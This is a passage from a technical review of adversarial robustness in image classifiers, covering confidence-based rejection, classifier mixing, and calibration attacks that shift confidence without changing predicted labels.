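L_EV rewards a high probability for the true class and penalises evidence for the wrong ones. The attack and the penalty both use D, Cui's divergence. A softmax over log α gives the class probabilities αₖ/S, so the log-parameters act like logits, but they also determine the total evidence S. If an attack changes every log-parameter by at most ρ, S changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ) and each probability by a factor of at most exp(2ρ), or about 11% and 22% for ρ = 0.1.

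EV-AT reached 71.84% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52% (lower is better), averaged over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for TRADES-AWP. With ℓ2 attacks, EV-AT reached 82.96% accuracy and an AUGRC of 2.49%, compared with 81.37% and 3.56% for IKL-AT. It also beat IKL-AT on both measures on TinyImageNet. EV-AT took about a third less time per epoch to train than TRADES-AWP.

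On CIFAR-100 with cutout, EV-AT had a lower average AUGRC than IKL-AT (16.96% against 17.95%). With basic augmentation, its average AUGRC was higher than IKL-AT's (18.02% against 17.52%), mainly because its accuracy under attack was three points lower.

Much of EV-AT's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from higher accuracy. Plain adversarial training has a higher AUROC than EV-AT in the table, on both clean and attacked images, and a higher average AUROC with three of the four augmentations. If EV-AT kept its accuracy but had the AUROC of plain adversarial training, its clean AUGRC would be 2.08% instead of 2.20%. EV-AT ranks correct predictions above wrong ones better than TRADES-AWP does, but about two thirds of its improvement in clean AUGRC over TRADES-AWP still comes from higher accuracy.

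EV-AT also includes weight perturbation, unlike plain adversarial training. Without weight perturbation, EV-AT's average AUGRC with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image, rises from 6.67% to 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% of plain adversarial training. IKL-AT is a fairer comparison because it uses the same weight perturbation, divergence and training schedule as EV-AT. EV-AT clearly beats it in both accuracy and ranking on clean CIFAR-10 images, which suggests the evidential part contributes something.

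The score used to rank the images also affects AUGRC. Sournac and colleagues describe this score as the entropy of the class probabilities, but the main results for EV-AT seem to use another score. In a separate test that uses entropy for every method, the baselines' results on clean images stay the same, while EV-AT's AUGRC with cutout rises from 2.64% to 2.85%. EV-AT still has the lowest average AUGRC in this test, but on clean images with cutout it ties with TRADES-EMFF.

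The AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 under AutoAttack are probably too high. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *MixedNUTS* that standard AutoAttack does not return a perturbed image when it fails to change the label. If the benchmark used its output directly, the correct predictions came from clean images and had higher confidence than they would under attack. The PGD results also suggest this. EV-AT with cutout had a higher (worse) AUGRC under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, 13.14% against 10.42%, although PGD-100 is the weaker attack. Its accuracy under PGD-100 was about 60%, so the formula gives an AUROC of only about 0.79. So confidence still helps to find mistakes under attack, but far less reliably than the AutoAttack figures suggest.

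### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Confidence that separates correct from wrong predictions can help decide which of two classifiers to trust. MixedNUTS combines a standard classifier, which is more accurate on clean images, with a robust one. It relies on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and needs no further training of either network.

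Confidence here means the margin, the difference between the two largest class probabilities. MixedNUTS gives the standard classifier's predicted class a probability of 1 and all others 0, then averages this with the robust classifier's probabilities, using a weight w of at least 0.5 for the robust one. If the two disagree, the robust classifier's label y wins against the standard classifier's label k when

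w · p_y > (1 − w) + w · pₖ, or p_y − pₖ > (1 − w)/w

With w = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. Suppose the standard classifier predicts "dog". If the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.20, its margin of 0.30 is above the threshold and the mixture predicts "cat". If it gives them 0.40 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10 and the mixture predicts "dog". The mixture is guaranteed to be robust on an image if the robust classifier stays correct with a margin above the threshold under every allowed perturbation, whatever the attack does to the standard classifier.

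For the mixture to work well, the robust classifier's margins on attacked images that it labels correctly should exceed its margins on clean images that it gets wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in the median margins of a varied set of robust networks. They strengthen it by transforming the robust classifier's logits:

1. Rescale each image's logits to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add a constant, then push low values towards zero.
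3. Raise the results to a power and multiply them by a scale factor.

Raising values to the fourth power widens a clear lead far more than a narrow one. Values of 2 and 1 become 16 and 1, while 1 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.66. The transformation hardly ever changes the predicted label, but it can change how images rank by confidence, and the resulting probabilities may not be calibrated.

A search over 512 combinations sets the constant, power and scale, which determine the weight w. On CIFAR, the search minimises the share of the robust classifier's mistakes on clean images that exceed the threshold, while keeping 98.5% of its correct predictions on attacked images above it. The table compares the mixture with its two components. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture.

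| Dataset | Standard, clean / robust | Robust, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87 points. The drawback is that both networks must run on every image.

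The standard classifier's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, which could hide weaknesses from gradient attacks. Bai and colleagues therefore took the attack gradients from a similar mixture with smooth outputs and mostly untransformed robust logits. Measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 41.80% with these gradients and 42.97% when the gradients had to pass fully through the transformation. The random-search attack found no vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed in the first case, and 12 in the second.

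## Rejecting adversarial inputs by their confidence

A classifier that may decline to answer can reject attacked images it would otherwise mislabel. The simplest rule returns the predicted label if the confidence is at least a threshold τ and rejects the input otherwise. This rule looks promising against PGD, because robust networks are usually much less confident in their mistakes under PGD than in their correct predictions. However, an attacker who knows the rule will also try to raise the confidence in a wrong label to at least τ, which PGD is not designed to do.

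### Robust error when the classifier may abstain

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) sets the confidence threshold τ so that the classifier keeps 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. With 1,000 correctly labeled validation images, τ is the eleventh-lowest confidence, so ten images fall below it. Other papers often keep 95%. The attacker cannot influence τ, because it depends only on clean images. Stutz and colleagues avoid AUROC because it also reflects thresholds that would reject far too many clean images to be useful.

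Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a version of robust error for classifiers that may reject. An image x with true label y counts as an error if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, reject} for some x′ within ε of x

The classifier may reject a perturbed image without penalty, but rejecting the clean image counts as an error. Otherwise, a classifier that rejected every input would have zero error.

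Stutz and colleagues define robust error slightly differently, dividing the number of images with a misclassified version above the threshold by the number with any version above it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attacker finds a confident mistake for 300, no version of another 100 reaches the threshold, and the classifier handles the other 600 correctly. The robust error is 300/900 = 33% by this ratio and 400/1,000 = 40% by Tramèr's definition, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

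To succeed, an attack must now produce a prediction that is both wrong and confident. Suppose τ is 0.6 and the attacker can reach two altered versions of a cat photograph. The network gives the first "cat" 0.10, "dog" 0.45 and "deer" 0.45, and the second "cat" 0.20 and "dog" 0.75. PGD maximises the cross-entropy of the true label, which is 2.30 for the first version and 1.61 for the second, so it selects the first. The classifier rejects that version because no class reaches 0.6, although it would have accepted the second as a dog.

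An attack that doesn't take the threshold into account can make rejection look far more effective than it is. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.62% without rejection and 84.32% on the predictions that passed the threshold. Under 100 steps of PGD, the same method reached only 58.21% with rejection. AutoAttack leaves images unperturbed when its attack on them fails, and it does not try to make its successes confident.

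### The confidence of an adversarially trained network

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that confidence separates right from wrong predictions near the data. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of at least p somewhere within the budget, the true class has at most 1 − p there, so the worst-case cross-entropy on that image is at least −ln(1 − p). If the average worst-case loss is L, Markov's inequality limits the share of such images:

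share of images with a wrong prediction of confidence p or more ≤ L / (−ln(1 − p))

With L = 0.5, the bound is 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99, but 72% for wrong predictions of any confidence. Adversarial training therefore controls confident mistakes better than unconfident ones. However, the bound is loose for real networks. The network in the earlier example, with 53% accuracy under attack, has a loss of L = 1.72, so its bound is 75% for p = 0.9 and 37% for p = 0.99.

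Wu, Jang and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained for a perturbation budget of about 0.03. They took 1,000 test images that the network labels correctly and ran PGD against each of the nine wrong classes, with 10 random starts and 100 steps, to maximize the network's confidence in that class. They kept the most confident mistake for each image. The table shows how many images still had a mistake with confidence above the threshold, and what share of the clean images the network accepted.

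| ℓ∞ budget | Mistakes, no rejection | Mistakes, τ = 0.90 | Mistakes, τ = 0.99 | Clean kept, τ = 0.90 | Clean kept, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 76.5% |

At a budget of 0.010, a confidence threshold of 0.90 removed four fifths of the mistakes. At the full training budget, it removed one seventh and rejected 10% of the clean images that the network had labelled correctly, which is a poor trade-off in most applications. Rejection barely helped a network with standard training. At a budget of 0.010, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images, and on 98.9% it still caused a mistake with confidence above 0.99.

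The results of such tests depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In a separate experiment, Wu, Jang and colleagues used a modified Carlini–Wagner attack at the full budget and found mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.9 for only 26 of 300 images. They inferred that the true share was very likely below 19%, but their own PGD attack then found such mistakes for 29.7% of the correctly labelled images.

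The paper suggested that requiring high confidence throughout a ball of radius 0.03 might be too strict. It proposed enforcing correct, confident predictions within a radius of about 0.01 and low confidence outside it.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues put a similar idea into practice. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become unsure as it moves away from a training image. Half of each batch consists of clean images with one-hot labels, and the other half of attacked images. The attack looks for the highest confidence in any class other than the true one:

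max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ)

The label of the attacked image mixes the one-hot label with the uniform distribution over the K classes:

label = λ · one-hot(y) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10 and ε = 0.03, which is about 7.7 of the 255 steps of a colour value. For ten classes, the label fades as follows:

| Perturbation, share of ε | In steps of 1/255 | λ | Label value, true class | Label value, each other class |
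|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A change of less than one step lowers the target confidence to about 0.41. The label is practically uniform from half the budget onwards, and Stutz and colleagues expect the network to extend this uniform output beyond ε and to other kinds of perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training requires confident predictions up to the edge of the ball and sets no target beyond it.

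The fading label also avoids conflicting training labels for nearby images. Suppose two points lie exactly ε apart and have different labels. Ordinary adversarial training uses both labels at both points, so the best classifier gets the rarer point wrong. In CCAT, the label of a perturbed point is uniform by the time it reaches the other point, so the other point's clean label remains the most likely one there, and the best classifier gets both right.

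The table gives robust error in percent for ResNet-20 networks, calculated with the ratio of Stutz and colleagues at a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images. Each image is scored by the worst result from up to seven attacks with many restarts, and most of these attacks maximise confidence. Plain adversarial training (AT) uses only attacked images. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all changes, and ℓ0 is the number of places the attacker changes.

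| Test perturbation | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 48.3 | 39.1 | 59.9 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 87.1 | 53.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 99.8 | 31.7 | 98.0 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 89.4 | 3.5 | 72.3 | 23.0 |

CCAT clearly does better on norms that neither method trained on, and on clean images. The claim about larger perturbations holds for SVHN and for MNIST, where the error at ε = 0.4 was 11.9% for CCAT and 100% for AT, but not for CIFAR-10, where both methods fail at twice the training budget. On CIFAR-10, CCAT is also worse than AT against the attack used in training. A network trained with TRADES had an error of only 43.5% there, but it had about ten times as many weights.

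These figures depend on how well the attacks worked, and CCAT is hard to attack. On SVHN, CCAT's error was 23.6% under the strongest single attack run, but 39.1% when taking the worst result for each image over all 84 runs. For adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, the corresponding errors were 52.1% and 56.0%. Since the additional runs raised CCAT's error so much, further attacks would probably find more mistakes.

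Pang and colleagues later compared CCAT with confidence rejection on a TRADES network, using ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and thresholds that kept 95% of correct predictions. Under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, accuracy on accepted images was 34.21% for CCAT and 53.69% for TRADES. The gap was smaller under ordinary PGD with 100 steps (51.68% against 57.62%). CCAT did better on clean images (92.44% against 86.07%) and under PGD at 16/255 (45.12% against 37.55%). None of these attacks targeted the rejection rule, so the results probably understate the errors of both methods.

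### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues' own method starts from true confidence, their term for the probability that the network gives to the true class. A rejection rule would ideally use this quantity. True confidence equals confidence when the prediction is right and is at most one minus the confidence when it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to one. So among inputs with a confidence above 0.5, true confidence is above 0.5 for every correct prediction and below 0.5 for every wrong one, whatever caused the mistake.

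The potential gain is large. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 53.58% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. A threshold on confidence that kept 95% of correct predictions raised it to 57.23%, and the same kind of threshold on true confidence to 88.75%. But true confidence requires the true label, which nobody has at test time. Pang and colleagues therefore add a small network that shares the classifier's features and outputs a correction A between 0 and 1. Rectified confidence is

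R = c · A

where c is the confidence. They train A so that R matches true confidence. Its ideal value A* is the probability of the true class divided by c, which is 1 for a correct prediction and less than 1 for a wrong one.

The separability theorem assumes that A is close enough to A*. One version of the condition is |A − A*| ≤ ξ/2 for some ξ below 1. If two inputs both meet it and both have a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), and the classifier is right on one and wrong on the other, then R is above 0.5 for the correct prediction and below 0.5 for the wrong one. The proof is short:

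1. If the prediction is right, A* = 1, so A is at least 1 − ξ/2 and R is at least c · (2 − ξ)/2. This exceeds 0.5 because c exceeds 1/(2 − ξ).
2. If the prediction is wrong, c · A* is the probability of the true class, which is at most 1 − c. R is then at most 1 − c + c · ξ/2, or 1 − c · (2 − ξ)/2, which is below 0.5 for the same reason.

For ξ = 0.5, A may be off by up to 0.25, and the confidence must exceed 0.667. At a confidence of 0.70, R is at least 0.525 for a correct prediction and at most 0.475 for a wrong one.

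When the classifier is confidently wrong, A* is close to zero, so A can meet the condition only if the extra network already detects that the prediction is doubtful. An attacker will look for images on which it does not. Pang and colleagues point out that any A better than a random guess at an input satisfies the condition for some ξ below 1, but as ξ approaches 1, so does the required confidence, and the attacker can choose inputs on which A is worse than a guess. They also estimate that achieving ξ = 0.1 is roughly as hard as a classification problem with 20 classes, and so expect 70% to 90% of ordinary CIFAR test images to satisfy the condition at that ξ. A would itself have to be robust to satisfy the condition at every point within the attack budget.

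The value of ξ is unknown at test time, and only about half of the attacked images met the confidence condition in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Their main results use rectified confidence alone, so they do not test the theorem's two-threshold rule. The gains are small. The table shows percent accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images under 100-step PGD.

| Training and rejection score | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | ℓ2, 128/255 |
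|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, confidence | 86.52 | 57.30 | 34.77 | 69.10 |
| AT, rectified confidence | 86.91 | 58.21 | 35.32 | 70.24 |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07 | 57.62 | 37.55 | 67.88 |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.47 | 58.52 | 38.06 | 68.97 |

Rectified confidence is consistently better, but by about one point, while true confidence would add 31. Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks to fool the classifier and raise the rejection score at the same time, and they report that their method still beat the baselines. In a later test with another group's attacks, described below, it showed no advantage.

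### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Small gains are what Tramèr's argument would lead one to expect. He proved that a classifier with a reject option that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier without one that is robust at ε/2. The construction takes a possibly attacked image x̂ and works as follows:

1. Run the rejecting classifier on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
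2. If it rejects, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point.

Suppose the original classifier is robust on a clean image x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the classifier accepts it. Every point within ε/2 of x̂ is within ε of x, where the classifier never accepts a wrong label, so the label the search returns is correct.

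This construction is hard to apply to deep networks because nobody can reliably search all the points around an image. Wu, Jang and colleagues had tried a similar but approximate method, which uses PGD to move each input to the most confident point nearby. With a radius of 0.010 for both attack and search, 352 of 9,000 attacks changed the predicted label. The search corrected 94 of these but made 27 of the other 8,648 predictions wrong. Their analysis also requires the two radii together to fit inside the region where confidence is reliable, which again halves the attack distance it covers if the radii are equal.

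Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a rejecting classifier that is robust at ε. The new classifier rejects an input if the original gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. If the new classifier accepted a misclassified input within ε of a clean image, the original would also mislabel the midpoint between them. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of the clean image, where the original is correct. The new classifier also rejects clean images within ε/2 of the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the original's robust accuracy at ε/2.

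Tramèr uses the result to check whether detector claims are plausible. If a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a computationally inefficient classifier can achieve 90% at 4/255 without rejecting inputs. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at that distance. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 perturbations of 2.9, which implies 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues evaluated an MNIST detector at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class.

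Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detection rule. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images do not. Many of the ten failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in place.

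The reduction does not prove that a large claim is false, because unlimited computation at test time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Certified results, which no attack can overturn, are also consistent with the factor of two. A certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

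CCAT's claims pass this check. Its 52.2% error on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 perturbations of size 2 implies about 48% accuracy at a distance of 1, and Tramèr's reference classifier had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. The check can only expose implausible claims, so passing it does not confirm CCAT's results. If the best classifiers reach 79% accuracy at 4/255 and about 67% at 8/255, rejection could, by this check, add about 12 points at 8/255 without implying a breakthrough.

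### Which perturbations a classifier may fairly reject

Robust error with rejection counts rejecting any perturbed image as a success, even if the change is tiny. This is hard to justify for a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and needs a person to step in. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, object to confidence thresholds, including CCAT's, for this reason. They instead use several networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about groups of classes, and the answers form a string of bits. If the string differs from a class's code in only a few bits, the method corrects it to that code, and otherwise it rejects the image.

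Correcting wrong bits makes the method reject fewer images but accept more misclassified ones. With 16 networks and class codes that differ in at least 8 bits, the method can correct up to 3 wrong bits. Fentham and colleagues' formula for ten classes gives a random string an 11% chance of receiving a label, compared with 0.015% without correction. They recommend the method only where some wrong answers are acceptable.

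Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, assign a loss of 1 to accepting an input with a wrong label, and a loss between 0 and 1 to rejecting a perturbed input. The rejection loss never increases with the perturbation size r. It can be a step, equal to 1 up to a fraction α of the budget ε and 0 beyond it, or a ramp such as (1 − r/ε)², which gives a loss of 0.25 for rejecting an input perturbed by half the budget. With the step, the total loss is Tramèr's robust error with rejection at α = 0 and the ordinary robust error at α = 1. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the step's total loss for all α from 0 to 1, because this curve determines the total loss for every rejection loss that never increases with r.

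The table gives their results in percent on 1,000 test images per dataset, with thresholds that kept 95% of correctly classified clean images. The attacks target each rejection rule specifically. Some try to produce a confident mistake, and others try to make the classifier reject an image after a small change.

| Method | SVHN, 8/255, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, 8/255, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, 16/255, α = 0 |
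|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, confidence | 53.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 89.5 |
| TRADES, confidence | 47.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.9 |
| CCAT | 54.7 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| AT, rectified confidence | 55.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 88.7 |
| AT, consistency check | 44.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 82.9 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 38.0 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 78.1 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, neither CCAT nor rectified confidence beats a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. Rectified and plain confidence differ by 1.2 points, which is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 images. CCAT is much worse, and on SVHN it loses the advantage over adversarial training that Stutz and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to the stronger attacks they used.

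In the α = 0.05 column, rejecting a change of up to 0.4/255 also counts as an error. CCAT's error rises to 100%, so for every image the attack found either a change of less than half a colour step that CCAT rejects or a larger one that causes a mistake. The fading label makes such rejections likely, because its target confidence has already dropped to 0.64 at 0.4/255. On MNIST, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection at ε = 0.4, but for 99.3% of test images it rejected some perturbation no larger than 0.02.

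Chen and colleagues propose the consistency check, which runs ten steps of PGD within a radius of about 1.4/255 around each input and rejects the input if the predicted label changes. This is a practical version of Tramèr's converse with a smaller radius. If the decision boundary lies at distance m from a clean image, the attacker must go 1.4/255 past it before the classifier accepts the wrong label. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can do this only if m is below about 6.6/255. A radius of 4/255 would lower this limit to 4/255, but the classifier would then reject all clean images within 4/255 of the boundary.

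The check lowers the error on CIFAR-10 by about seven points at 8/255, within the 12 points that seemed plausible. Its advantage depends on how rejections are penalized. On MNIST with the quadratic ramp, its error for TRADES at the training budget was 13.0%, against 7.5% for a plain confidence threshold, because it rejects many large perturbations that the network could have classified. It also needs ten gradient computations for every prediction. The attacks have to approximate the gradient of the PGD search inside the defence, so the true errors may be higher than those in the table.

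## Attacks that change confidence but not the predicted label

An attacker can harm a system that relies on confidence without causing a single new misclassification. A confidence attack searches the threat model for a small perturbation that raises or lowers the confidence while the predicted label stays the same. For an image x with predicted label ŷ, the attack that lowers confidence solves

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of p_ŷ(x + δ), subject to p_ŷ(x + δ) ≥ pₖ(x + δ) for every class k

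An attack can lower a classifier's confidence by minimising the probability of the predicted label while keeping that label the same, or raise it by maximising that probability under the same constraint. Robust accuracy depends only on labels, so neither attack changes it, even if a perturbation cuts the confidence in "cat" from 0.98 to 0.12 and the predicted label is still "cat".

### Harm to a system with human review

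Suppose a hospital classifier labels 1,000 scans, 900 of them correctly, and sends every case with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor. Without an attack, 50 of the correct predictions and 80 of the 100 mistakes fall below the threshold. Without changing any labels, an attacker could push 600 correct predictions below 0.8, raise 70 of those 80 mistakes above it, or do both.

| Attack | Accuracy of the classifier | Cases sent to the doctor | Mistakes nobody reviews |
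|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 130 | 20 |
| Lower confidence on correct predictions | 90% | 730 | 20 |
| Raise confidence on mistakes | 90% | 60 | 90 |
| Both | 90% | 660 | 90 |

Lowering confidence sends the doctor many cases that did not need review, and raising it lets errors pass without review. Each scan keeps its predicted label, so accuracy, the error rate of each class and the list of misclassified scans are the same in every row. An operator who checks only the labels would therefore not detect the attack, however much labelled test data they had.

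Monitoring calibration would reveal many of these attacks, but it also gives the attacker another target. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) point out that an operator may withdraw a classifier when its calibration looks abnormal, so an attacker who damages calibration can force a shutdown. They also describe a lender that sets interest rates based on a classifier's confidence. If an attack makes the lender underestimate risk, customers default unexpectedly. If it makes the lender overestimate risk, the loans become too expensive to compete.

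*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) was the first paper to study such attacks on classifiers that may reject inputs. The attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, without changing the predicted label. If it succeeds on enough images, wrong predictions have higher confidence than correct ones, so a confidence threshold accepts the wrong predictions and rejects the correct ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label) gets worse.

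This attacker must know the true labels to choose whether to raise or lower confidence on each image. Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who does not know the labels and shifts confidence in the same direction on every image. In the hospital example, raising confidence on all 1,000 scans would do as much harm as raising it only on mistakes, because higher confidence on a correct prediction does no damage.

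### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compare four objectives, all with the constraint that the label stays the same:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probability of the predicted class and the largest other probability.
- The overconfidence attack minimises one minus the confidence.
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the first objective on correct predictions and the second on wrong ones, the same directions that Galil and El-Yaniv chose.
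- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it, which produces less suspicious values.

In theory, an attack that maximizes miscalibration can raise the ECE of a classifier with accuracy a and K classes to 1 − a/K. The correct predictions would all have the lowest possible confidence, 1/K, and contribute a · (1 − 1/K), while the wrong ones would have confidence 1 and contribute 1 − a.

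Obadinma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They attacked the networks with a version of Square that keeps a random change only if it improves the objective and leaves the predicted label unchanged. The attack uses the network's output probabilities but not its weights. Perturbations were limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05, about 13/255, and each test used 500 images and up to 1,000 steps. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over three training runs.

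| Network and dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 3.5 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4 | 57.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
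| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 13.7 | 42.6 | 8.1 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 4.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 51.9 | 45.4 |

ECE is a poor measure of the damage done by the overconfidence attack. By ECE, the attack looks harmless here and even improves the calibration of underconfident networks. On GTSRB, it raised the ResNet's mean confidence to 0.998, although 2.8% of the predictions are wrong. Even if the wrong predictions account for the entire 0.002 shortfall from full confidence, their mean confidence must be above 0.9. A system that sends low-confidence predictions to a human reviewer would therefore send almost none of the mistakes. Yet the ECE is 2.9%, because it can hardly exceed the error rate when every prediction is confident.

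On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack brought the ResNet's ECE to 60.6%, well short of the theoretical 99.1%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps. The objective may be another reason, since the gap between the top two classes is already zero when they tie at 0.45 each, far above the minimum confidence of 0.01. The attack still badly damaged the ranking of predictions by confidence. Mean confidence under the attack was 0.502. Together with the ECE, the accuracy and the earlier upper bound on ECE, this implies a mean confidence of at least about 0.95 on wrong predictions and at most about 0.44 on correct ones.

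Half of the underconfidence attacks on the CIFAR-100 ResNet needed no more than about 43 queries. Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For images with a confidence near 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it towards 1 took 36.5. For the ViT, the figures were 20 and 884. Part of the difference comes from the softmax function. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.20. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces the gap by only 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 requires an increase of 2.40.

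Detectors built for ordinary adversarial examples do worse on confidence attacks. A detector that analyses the frequencies in an image separated ordinary Square attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Its AUROC was 0.71 for Square attacks that lowered confidence and 0.52, almost chance, for those that raised it. The detector did better on PGD attacks that raised confidence, with an AUROC of 0.94.

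### Recalibration and adversarial training as defences

Obadinma and colleagues then ran the maximum miscalibration attack on networks with various defences. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE after the attack, in percent.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
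| Training on confidence attacks | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial attack on attackers | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

Temperature scaling hardly helps, because a single temperature cannot both raise the confidence of correct predictions and lower that of wrong ones. Adversarial training reduces the damage on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it lowers accuracy by nine points and still leaves an ECE of 43.1%. Training on confidence attacks was less effective than ordinary adversarial training, though the comparison does not isolate the type of attack, since ordinary training used a budget of 0.1 and training on confidence attacks used 0.05.

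Adversarial attack on attackers, one of the two defences with the lowest errors, slightly alters the network's outputs so that a search based on them goes in the wrong direction. That is a plausible defence against Square, but the defence's low error may not carry over to an attacker with access to the network's gradients, who would not depend on those outputs.

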